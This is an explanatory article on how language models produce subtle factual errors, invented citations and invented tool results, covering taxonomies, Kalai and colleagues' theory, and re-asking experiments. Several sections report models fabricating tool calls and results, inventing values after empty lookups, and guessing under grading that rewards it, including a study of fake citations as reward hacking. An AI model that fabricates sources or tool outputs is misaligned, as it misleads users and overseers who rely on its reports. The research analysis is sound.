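# Subtle Factual Errors and Outright Fabrication in Language Model Outputs: Mechanisms and Remedies

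## Three kinds of false output and how a model produces them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to summarise research, draft documents and look things up. Some of what they write is false, which is commonly called "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Other researchers define the word differently, and it covers errors that look very different from one another. Researchers disagree about whether these errors are one kind of failure or several.

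Suppose a doctor asks an assistant that can query a clinical trial registry for a short report on a trial of a blood-pressure drug. The report is well written but contains three errors. It gives the daily dose as 40 mg, when patients took 45 mg. It cites a paper on the trial by "Larsen and colleagues", with a journal and year, but no such paper exists. It also lists 312 participants as the result of a registry lookup that returned nothing.

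The wrong dose is a near-miss, a false statement close to a true one. The Larsen paper is an invented reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. A real paper cited with the wrong year would be a near-miss. The 312 is an invented tool result, a value the model presents as a tool's output although no tool returned it.

### Writing by prediction

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) put a token at about three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

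If t₁ … tₘ are the tokens of a text, the probability D of the whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that any model that predicts the next token can therefore also generate text, though prediction and generation make different demands. Suppose that after the words "the daily dose was" the model gives 40 a probability of 35%, gives 45 a probability of 30%, and spreads the rest over other doses (these figures are invented too). This is a reasonable prediction because it reflects real uncertainty. But the sentence has room for only one number, and a near-miss can enter when the software picks it. If the software picks 40, the report reads "40 mg", and the doctor doesn't see that the model gave the correct dose, 45 mg, a probability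 of 30%.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a huge body of text well. Parametric memory is what the model can then state from those weights alone, without documents or tools. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the term for the 400 million weights of a model called BART. In a test on quiz questions, they gave BART the opening "The Sun", and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel "The Sun Also Rises" without a list of novels to consult.

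What a model recalls from parametric memory depends on how the question is asked. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example to distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall when asked a particular question.

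The model produced the Larsen citation in the same way as Hemingway's title. The report had reached a point where a reference belongs, and the model had learned in pretraining what references usually look like. A surname common in the field is a plausible start, followed by a plausible title containing the drug's name, a plausible journal and a year. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the model samples a token that fits locally but leads away from the facts, every later token is conditioned on it, and the text stays fluent but unsupported. The likeliest continuation of "The Sun" was the title of a real book, but the continuation of "Larsen" did not match any real paper.

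The model could instead have written that it knew of no paper. Whether it does so depends a good deal on fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining just continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it to behave like a helpful assistant, typically using human ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, or say it does not know, but not reliably. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

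### Adding documents and tools

A model's parametric memory, the information stored in its weights, comes only from its training text, so it holds nothing about private records or this morning's data. Retrieval can supply some of what is missing. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, used a search program to pick the five or ten that best matched a question, and added their text to the question before the model wrote its answer. The model isn't restricted to those passages and can still draw on its weights. In one question set, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. This is useful in a quiz, but in a report on a drug trial, a reader may think such an answer came from the documents.

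Tools extend the same idea to databases, calculators and web searches. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for Claude, is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." A harness, the software around the model, does the running. For the registry lookup the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the doctor's request together with descriptions of the available tools. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the model's standing instructions, so they reach the model as part of its input text.
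2. The model writes a call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format that names the registry tool and the trial to look up.
3. The harness reads the call and queries the real registry.
4. The harness adds whatever came back to the text and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The model continues, either with another call or with its answer.

In OpenAI's weather example of the loop, a tool returns a small record containing the temperature 25, and the model writes that Paris is at 25C today. No step in the loop compares that sentence with the record.

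*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) expresses the last step in symbols. The tool τ turns a call c into a payload z = τ(c), and the model M produces a response y = M(q, s, c, z), where q is the user's question and s the standing instructions. The payload is one of four inputs, and the model produces a response whether or not z contains anything usable. One kind of payload in the paper's tests matches the doctor's case almost exactly. It has a status of "ok", an empty data field, and a message that the query ran and matched no rows. The model produces the 312 at step 5, after the harness has worked correctly and the text already shows that the registry gave no number.

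A model can also get there more crudely by writing both the tool call and its result, since both are text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models often faked both when a task required a tool they lacked, as if a database had answered. In this case, the error enters at step 2, and the harness runs nothing.

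### One failure or several

On one view, the differences between these mechanisms don't matter. Sharpton and colleagues write that the same mechanism "produces accurate and fabricated content with equal confidence". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, stress that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, and they do not regard the falsehoods as malfunctions. Live Science's *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating'* makes the same argument, describing ChatGPT as "bullshitting even when it says true things", where bullshit means speech produced without regard to truth. By this argument, 40, Larsen and 312 in the doctor's report are each a plausible continuation of the text before them, and so is every correct sentence in the report. An empty registry record changes the text that the model continues, but the model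 still produces a plausible continuation.

In the most rigorous version of this argument, Kalai and colleagues trace errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever its architecture, rather than to word-by-word writing. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and they extend the analysis to models that search and retrieve. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also stresses how developers score models. A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. This scoring would favour made-up doses, papers and participant counts alike.

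The simple form of this argument is incomplete, because a process that produces both true and false statements cannot by itself explain why a particular statement came out false. The assistant got the drug's name right and the dose wrong, so something must have differed between the two. Kalai and colleagues trace errors to several sources, including facts that follow no learnable pattern and models too crude for the task. Even the strongest argument for a common process therefore allows for different causes within that process.

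The opposing view starts from the information available to the model. The right dose may well have been in its weights, no true version of the Larsen paper existed, and the truth about the registry lookup was in plain text a few lines above the answer. Calderon and colleagues make a similar argument about memory alone. They point out that accuracy scores don't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it stores but can't retrieve, though the two "imply different limitations and solutions". Missing facts call for a larger model or more training data, while stored facts call for better ways of retrieving them.

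The evidence from tool use is harder to reconcile with the one-process view. Sethi and colleagues used only fictional records, so none of the answers could have been in parametric memory. They instructed their main test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With that instruction, the model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported its failure as an error; without it, the model did so in 1.2% of cases. When the tool reported success but withheld the value, the model with the instruction invented a value or an excuse in up to 45.3% of cases, and in 8.1% when the result was empty. Memory was equally useless in every condition, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) suggests a similar weakness. Invented results clustered in runs where the model had retried a failing call at most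 once, and the most harmful failures returned a plausible fragment that the model did not question.

If the failures arise in different places, a remedy aimed at one may miss the others. The same work describes a monitor that uses code to check a model's claims against its tool outputs. It catches inventions that this comparison can reveal, but a dose written from memory has no tool output to check against. A remedy for one kind of error can also make others worse. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that scores knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following errors separately, reports that extra training on reasoning reduced reasoning errors but made the model worse on knowledge and instruction following.

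### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Some of this disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. They may be asking whether the errors look different, have different causes, or respond to different remedies. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

Few dispute that subtle factual errors and outright fabrications look different, and published classifications such as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) list incorrect facts and fabricated entities separately. Still, some outputs fit either category. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's 2001 dissertation, it gave a wrong title and the year 2002. That answer could be classified as a real work with wrong details or as an invented work.

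The form of a false output doesn't reliably show its cause. A model could write the same sentence giving the dose as 40 mg instead of 45 for any of four reasons. It could be an error from missing knowledge, meaning that the model gives a false answer under every wording anyone tests, or an error despite knowledge, where another wording brings out 45. The model might also have misread a document that said 45, or its training text might have contained the wrong figure. A single cause can also produce different false outputs. A model whose weights hold nothing about the trial may give a wrong dose to a doctor who asks for the dose, and the Larsen paper to a doctor who asks for a source.

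Causes and remedies also don't match one to one. A person who checks the registry and the journal's website will catch all three errors, whatever caused them. And a single cause may need two remedies. When the model lacks a fact, retrieval helps if a document contains it. If no document does, the model can only respond honestly by abstaining.

Inferring an error's cause from the remedy that fixes it needs the most care. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts confident errors by whether some rewording of the question, or some change of settings, yields the right answer. Kim and colleagues reason that if the two groups are really distinct, existing methods should work unequally on them, and they find that methods for correcting errors are far more effective on the group that rewording can fix. This is useful for choosing a remedy but is weaker evidence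 about causes. Kim and colleagues defined the groups by their response to rewording, so part of the difference is built in, and they note that testing more wordings can move an error out of the group that resists correction. An error that survives every tested wording may reflect a fact that the weights never held, or one that they hold but no tested wording has elicited. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two cases, which is one reason some researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from the model's internal activations.

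## Classifications of false statements and the theory of a common cause

Comparing the causes of false outputs requires classifying the outputs first, and researchers disagree on how. They differ mainly over whether to compare an output with the text the model was given, the facts of the world, or the text the model learned from. The doctor's three errors fall into different categories depending on which standard is used.

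### What the output should match

In their 2023 survey, Ji and colleagues dealt with programs that summarise, translate or otherwise work from a given text. They call output an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts that text, and an extrinsic hallucination if the text can neither confirm nor refute it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, thought this too narrow for assistants, which mostly answer open questions and mostly make factual errors. They separate failures of faithfulness from failures of factuality. A summary is unfaithful if it places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the supplied passage gave the Great Lakes region. They divide factual errors into contradictions and fabrications. Naming Edison as the inventor of the telephone is a factual contradiction, since Bell is credited with inventing it. Blaming the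 Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" is a factual fabrication, because no such animal existed.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that a factual mistake isn't always a hallucination. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or its input (intrinsic), whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" has been wrong since the 2024 Paris Games, but it matches the training data, so it isn't a hallucination. If a document says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the model reports that according to the document they took place in Paris, the answer is a hallucination even though it may be factual. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits a similar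 distinction to Augenstein and colleagues (2024), who argued that factuality must be checked against an outside authority, whereas hallucination can be checked against the evidence the model should have used.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the finest classification of the four, dividing Huang's two categories into 11 types. Seven concern faithfulness, including contradicting the input, adding baseless information and omitting details. The other four are factual recall errors, factual inference errors, fabricated entities and fictional attributions (unverifiable claims about real things).

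Applied to the doctor's report, the definitions give these results:

| Scheme | Wrong dose (40 mg) | Larsen paper | 312 participants, "from the registry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic as a report of the lookup, extrinsic as a claim about the trial |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication | Context inconsistency, if the empty record counts as context |
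| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic if the training text had 45, no hallucination if it had 40 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Xu and colleagues | Factual recall error | Fabricated entity | Baseless information, contradiction with input or fictional attribution |

Ji's test groups the near-miss with the invented reference, because neither can be checked against the model's input. Huang and Xu classify them separately. How Bang classifies the dose depends on what the training text contained, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

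The invented tool result is hard to classify because it contains two claims. The first, that 312 people took part in the trial, could be true by luck. The second, that the registry returned that number, is false however many people took part. Xu's definitions are written in terms of an instruction, an input context and an output, and don't mention tools, so someone applying them must first decide whether the registry's reply counts as input.

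Finer categories help show which errors are hard to detect. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors of each type in correct outputs, then trained models on about 90,000 examples to find and label them. The main model chose the right label for 83% of the test samples. But on the F1 scale, where 100 means no misses and no false alarms, it scored only 35.9 for factual recall errors and 26.9 for factual inference errors, and it often marked these errors as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge. Such near-misses are hard to catch for a checker that doesn't know the facts either. Because GPT-4o was told which errors to plant, the experiment is not evidence that models produce the 11 types in 11 different ways.

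### Competing meanings of "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer the clinical term "confabulation", which traditionally means filling gaps in memory with false stories told with full confidence, but it has proved no more precise. Farquhar and colleagues gave it one meaning in their 2024 work on detecting hallucinations, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the same idea. Kim and colleagues, Marín's *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), and *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific error detection, each use it differently.

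Two assistants might both get the trial's dose wrong. One answers 40 mg under every wording and setting, while the other answers 40, 45 and 50 mg when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Whose definition | What counts as confabulation | Steady 40 mg | Erratic 40, 45, 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Arbitrary answers that change between samples | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers that stay wrong whatever the wording, random seed or temperature | Yes | No |
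| Marín | Content outside the normal range of answers | No | No |
| *ReFACT* | Plausible text with a subtle inaccuracy | Yes | Yes, when it gives 40 or 50 |

Farquhar's and Kim's definitions classify both assistants in opposite ways. Under Kim's, a single run that yields 45 shows that the model can answer correctly, so its other answers are "semantic illusions". A detector that works well on one group's confabulations may therefore fail to detect another's. *Confabulation* (2024) goes further and defines the word as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story, which has benefits for communication as well as risks.

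### From judging validity to writing errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues avoid these disputes by dividing all plausible texts into errors, E, and valid texts, V. They then ask how often a model that has only been pretrained will write something from E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model cannot simply be repeating falsehoods.

Their central idea is that writing valid text is harder than recognising it. To make this exact, they set up a test. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution, which is always valid. On tails, pick one of the errors at random, with each equally likely. The task is to say whether the text is valid, and any language model can serve as the judge. If |E| is the number of possible errors, call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The result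 links the two tasks:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, in the sense given in step 3. The proof has a separate part for each of the two ways to fail the test.

1. Some errors pass as valid because the model gives them a probability above 1/|E|. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors come up only on tails. The model writes the same text with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. So these errors add at least twice as much to the writing rate as to the judging rate.
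2. Some valid texts fail because the model gives them a probability of 1/|E| or less. Call every text at or below that line the low group. Valid texts come up only on heads, so the rate of these mistakes is half the share of training text that falls in the low group.
3. A calibrated model writes from the low group about as often as the training distribution does, and δ is the gap between the two. The valid texts in the group can account for only a little of what the model writes there, at most |V| texts with a probability of 1/|E| each. The rest must be errors.
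4. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

We can check the formula on a birthday the model doesn't know. If we ignore abstention, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one. The test is therefore wrong whenever the coin lands heads, an error rate of 1/2. Since δ is zero here, the formula predicts that the model will write a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. This agrees with the error rate of picking one of 365 dates at random, which is also 99.7%.

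Much of the argument depends on calibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if a model could predict its training text better by scaling up the probability of every output above the threshold, further training would make that adjustment. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but this is consistent with the theorem because the model's δ is large.

People often miss this condition. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university guide that lists the paper among its references, calls hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion and describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant can change its calibration.

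The theorem covers so much partly because it ignores differences between errors. A text with one wrong digit and a text with ten invented papers each count as one member of E. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives an example where a model had to say what PGGB stands for. The same definition of hallucination covers both of its wrong candidates, a real company (Pacific Gas and Electric) and a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that doesn't exist. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework had no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is anything the document distribution contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. The newer theorem lets E contain real falsehoods, but the proof uses only their absence from the training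 text.

### Facts that appear only once

Using the theorem to predict which subjects will produce errors requires an estimate of how hard statements about them are to judge. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues base this estimate on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

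The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it, and a calibrated model has to guess those. The model may not get the birthdays that appear once wrong, since it could memorise all of them.

The full bound has some corrections. If s is the share of the N training examples that state a once-seen fact, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%:

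error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person, s at 20% and perfect calibration, the corrections subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 points, leaving a lower bound of 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 points, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit for the best calibrated model, which is about 20.1% with the larger data set. In this simplified setting, the once-seen share therefore almost entirely determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

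The dose used in an obscure trial fits this account fairly well. Doses are less arbitrary than birthdays because manufacturers favour certain round numbers, and a model that has learned the usual doses will often guess close to the truth. A model that doesn't know the dose could therefore produce a near-miss. Capital cities, by contrast, appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

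References fit this pattern much less well than one might expect. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references have been a prominent problem. Their explanation is that a neural network may model a list of publications poorly, and less reliably than a database of titles would.

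In the theory, "poor model" means that even the best available setting of the weights would judge validity badly. An old program that looked only at the previous two words could not tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", and would be wrong at least half the time when sentences about "she" and "he" were equally common. Counting letters is a modern example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that DEEPSEEK contained two or three Ds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, correctly found one. The explanation is still weak for references, because Kalai and colleagues do not measure how well the best setting of the weights would judge them. The only evidence that the model is poor is the error they want to explain.

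### Why grading rewards guessing

The theorem covers only pretraining, and developers work hard afterward to make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored undermines this work. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 35% chance of being right is worth 0.35 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

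They compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions to show the effect:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, with more than three times as many errors.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. The 35% guess now loses 1.6 points on average, while an answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2. Applying the same penalty to the percentages above gives o4-mini −210 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −46, which reverses their order. A model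 that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the idea "isn't new", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had seen the problem with right-or-wrong grading. They add that mainstream tests must change, because a few special tests for hallucination cannot outweigh them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in fine-tuning. Reward models learn from human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

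All this shows that guessing is rewarded. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to test whether the reward causes models to guess at references. Naboulsi describes the study as an experimental complement to Kalai's analysis, which identifies both missing knowledge and rewards as causes but does not separate them experimentally. After fixing the hypotheses, Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models taken from different stages of training. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure real ones, and some had no correct source.

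Naboulsi reasoned that if missing knowledge were the whole explanation, models should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, because they can recall a source for neither. If rewards were responsible, fine-tuning should increase invention most where invention is most tempting. Fine-tuning raised the overall rate of invention from 4.8% to 56.7%, and the effect of asking for citations was 47.8 percentage points larger in fine-tuned versions than in base versions. But the increase was not concentrated where the reward account predicted, and adding three more versions did not change that. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply follow an instruction to give sources would produce much the same results. Settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

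### Indifference to truth

In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for a common cause on philosophical grounds. They draw on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. IIT Library quotes their central claim that models are "not designed to represent the world at all" and are instead built to produce convincing text.

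Hicks moves too quickly from what a system is built to do to what it has learned. A program built only to predict text will predict better if it picks up the facts that the text depends on. Kalai and colleagues don't answer Hicks directly, but their paper supports this reply. Models make far fewer mistakes about capital cities than about obscure birthdays, which would be strange if truth had no influence on the output. The paper also cites work showing that models' internal activations carry signals about whether an answer is accurate.

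Hicks and colleagues could respond that models follow the truth only where their training text happens to repeat it. That may well be right, but then indifference is only part of the explanation.

### The empty registry record

The invented tool result is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Kalai and colleagues have a version of the theorem that includes the prompt, and in the doctor's case the prompt contains the empty record. A valid response reports that the lookup found nothing. A competent model should rarely misjudge one, because it can check the response against text a few lines above without knowing anything about the trial. The bound then drops to zero or below. The invented result doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the 312. The once-seen bound doesn't explain it either, because the lookup result is in the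 prompt.

Other parts of the theory might apply. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of error, and a model trained on many successful lookups and few empty ones may continue as if an empty lookup had succeeded. This explanation is plausible and testable, but they don't test it in their papers.

The grading argument comes closer to explaining this case. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails. If a test checks only the final number, answering 312 has a small chance of earning a point, while honestly reporting the failed search has none. This could explain why the model supplies a number. It is less clear why the model would attribute that number to the registry, unless training has also rewarded answers that merely look well sourced.

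The grading argument explains less well the experiments by Sethi and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash invented far more when a tool reported success but withheld the value than when it reported an error. The records were fictional, so a guess had almost no chance of being right in either case, and the expected reward for guessing was practically the same. Training may have given the model a general habit of guessing, but the difference in how much it invented must come from how it handles the two kinds of message.

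## Experiments that re-ask, resample or compare answers

A model that has given the wrong dose may give the right one if the doctor asks again. Several research groups have built experiments on this, in which they ask a model one question many times, change the question's wording or the text around it, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments need no access to a model's weights, so outsiders can run them on commercial models. Nearly all use short factual questions that the model answers from parametric memory, so they are closely relevant to the wrong dose, less relevant to the Larsen paper, and hardly relevant to the 312 participants.

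### Establishing what a model knows, then making it fail

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) worked out the basic design in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They started with about 30,000 questions from each of two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and gave them to three small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered every question six times, once by taking the most likely token at each step and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were. They excluded the roughly 5% of questions that fell in between.

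They then went back to the questions that a model knew and asked them again in four settings:

- The truthful setting opened with an instruction to be accurate.
- The persona setting put the request in the voice of a character, such as a jittery grandmother or a bartender.
- The Alice-Bob setting told a story, complete with typos, about a student who faces a hard test and only needs to pass it.
- The snowballing setting placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real one. One of these gave helium as the element with the symbol H.

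The models got between 4% and 24% of these well-known questions wrong. Snowballing caused the most errors, as expected, but errors also appeared when the prompt only asked for the truth. There, Llama named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, and Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Both answers were near-misses, and both models had previously answered correctly six times out of six.

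The number of worked examples in the prompt may explain some of the lower rates. The knowledge test gave the model three before each question, while the truthful setting gave only one, so the instruction wasn't the only thing that changed.

Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct the errors with a single sentence telling the model to be entirely factual regardless of any problems in the text. Across the models, question sets and settings, this fixed 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of those made because they lacked the knowledge. They attributed the few successes in the second group to questions they had misclassified.

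The 51% comes from Mistral in the snowballing setting, where the corrective sentence had a misleading context to counteract. In the truthful setting, the prompt already asked for factual answers, so the corrective sentence nearly repeated it, yet 17% to 34% of the errors still disappeared. The content of the instruction probably doesn't explain that. It seems more likely that any change to the surrounding text would have corrected some of these answers, which fits a model that stores the fact but doesn't produce it reliably.

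The questions themselves don't seem to cause the errors either. Any two of the models knew largely the same facts. On TriviaQA, both knew about 80% of the questions that either one knew. But when Simhi and colleagues compared the errors two models made on questions both knew, the overlap was only 10% to 36%, so when one model got a known fact wrong under pressure, the other usually got it right.

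All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the 4% to 24% does not estimate today's error rates. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave the same models prompts closer to what ordinary users write, and the models still wrongly answered about 4% to 11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

### Facts that newer models store but don't recall

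The six-answer test can classify a fact as unknown when the model has stored it but fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues designed a test with a looser standard for counting a fact as stored, and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The experiment tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and letting it continue, or by ending the passage with a direct question. More than half of eight attempts had to be right. To test whether the model could recall the fact without the article, the experiment used four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed, and again required a majority of correct answers on each.

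GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered directly. When they could first write out some reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%.

The definitions widen this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one prompt, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so three out of four is a failure. Even so, chance would not produce the pattern of failures. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but its recall of stored facts dropped from 84.6% to 63.3%. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Yet reversing the question made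 it no harder when the models only had to pick the answer from a list, so they must store the link between the two names in some form.

This complicates the idea that models get rare facts wrong because they have to guess them. Many of the rare facts in this test were in the models' weights, but the models failed to recall them. The result doesn't contradict the theory of Kalai and colleagues, though, because the facts came from little-read Wikipedia pages, and developers train heavily on Wikipedia. A birthday that appears once in a forgotten newspaper is rarer, and so, perhaps, is the dose in an obscure trial.

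### Sorting errors by rewording

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that new wordings, instructions or settings brought out the right answer to about 62% of the questions that a model had first got wrong. These results can both be true because Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance, which stays the same if a new wording makes the model lose one correct answer and gain another.

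Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. The word meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of the papers, any factual error in 40%, a departure from a source document in 21%, and an inconsistency within one response in 4%. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Nearly half of the 31 papers that reached the audit's last stage concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether a different wording would have been enough.

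Their remedy is to make re-asking part of the definition. A hallucination, for them, is a confident wrong answer. To sort one, they put the question to the model again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for randomness, none of which adds any information. One set of instructions only asks for a short answer. A second set adds an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. In the terms used here, the rule and its results with ten paraphrases look like this:

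| Label | Condition | Share of wrong answers, no invitation | Share with the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error despite knowledge | At least one variation gives the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | None is right, and at least one says "I don't know" or similar | 2% | 32% |
| Error from missing knowledge | None is right, and all are confident | 36% | 4% |

A single "I don't know" among all the variations is enough to move a question into the middle row. The drop from 36% to 4% therefore shows that the models could express doubt about most of the facts they lacked, but not that a model would abstain on a given occasion, even with permission. The result is still encouraging for efforts to reduce this kind of error by training models to abstain, since there seems to be doubt for the training to build on.

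A rule that depends on the number of wordings is useful only if the labels stop changing as wordings are added, and they largely do. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across different random settings, the labels agreed 85% of the time, even though Llama produced identical text only 34% of the time.

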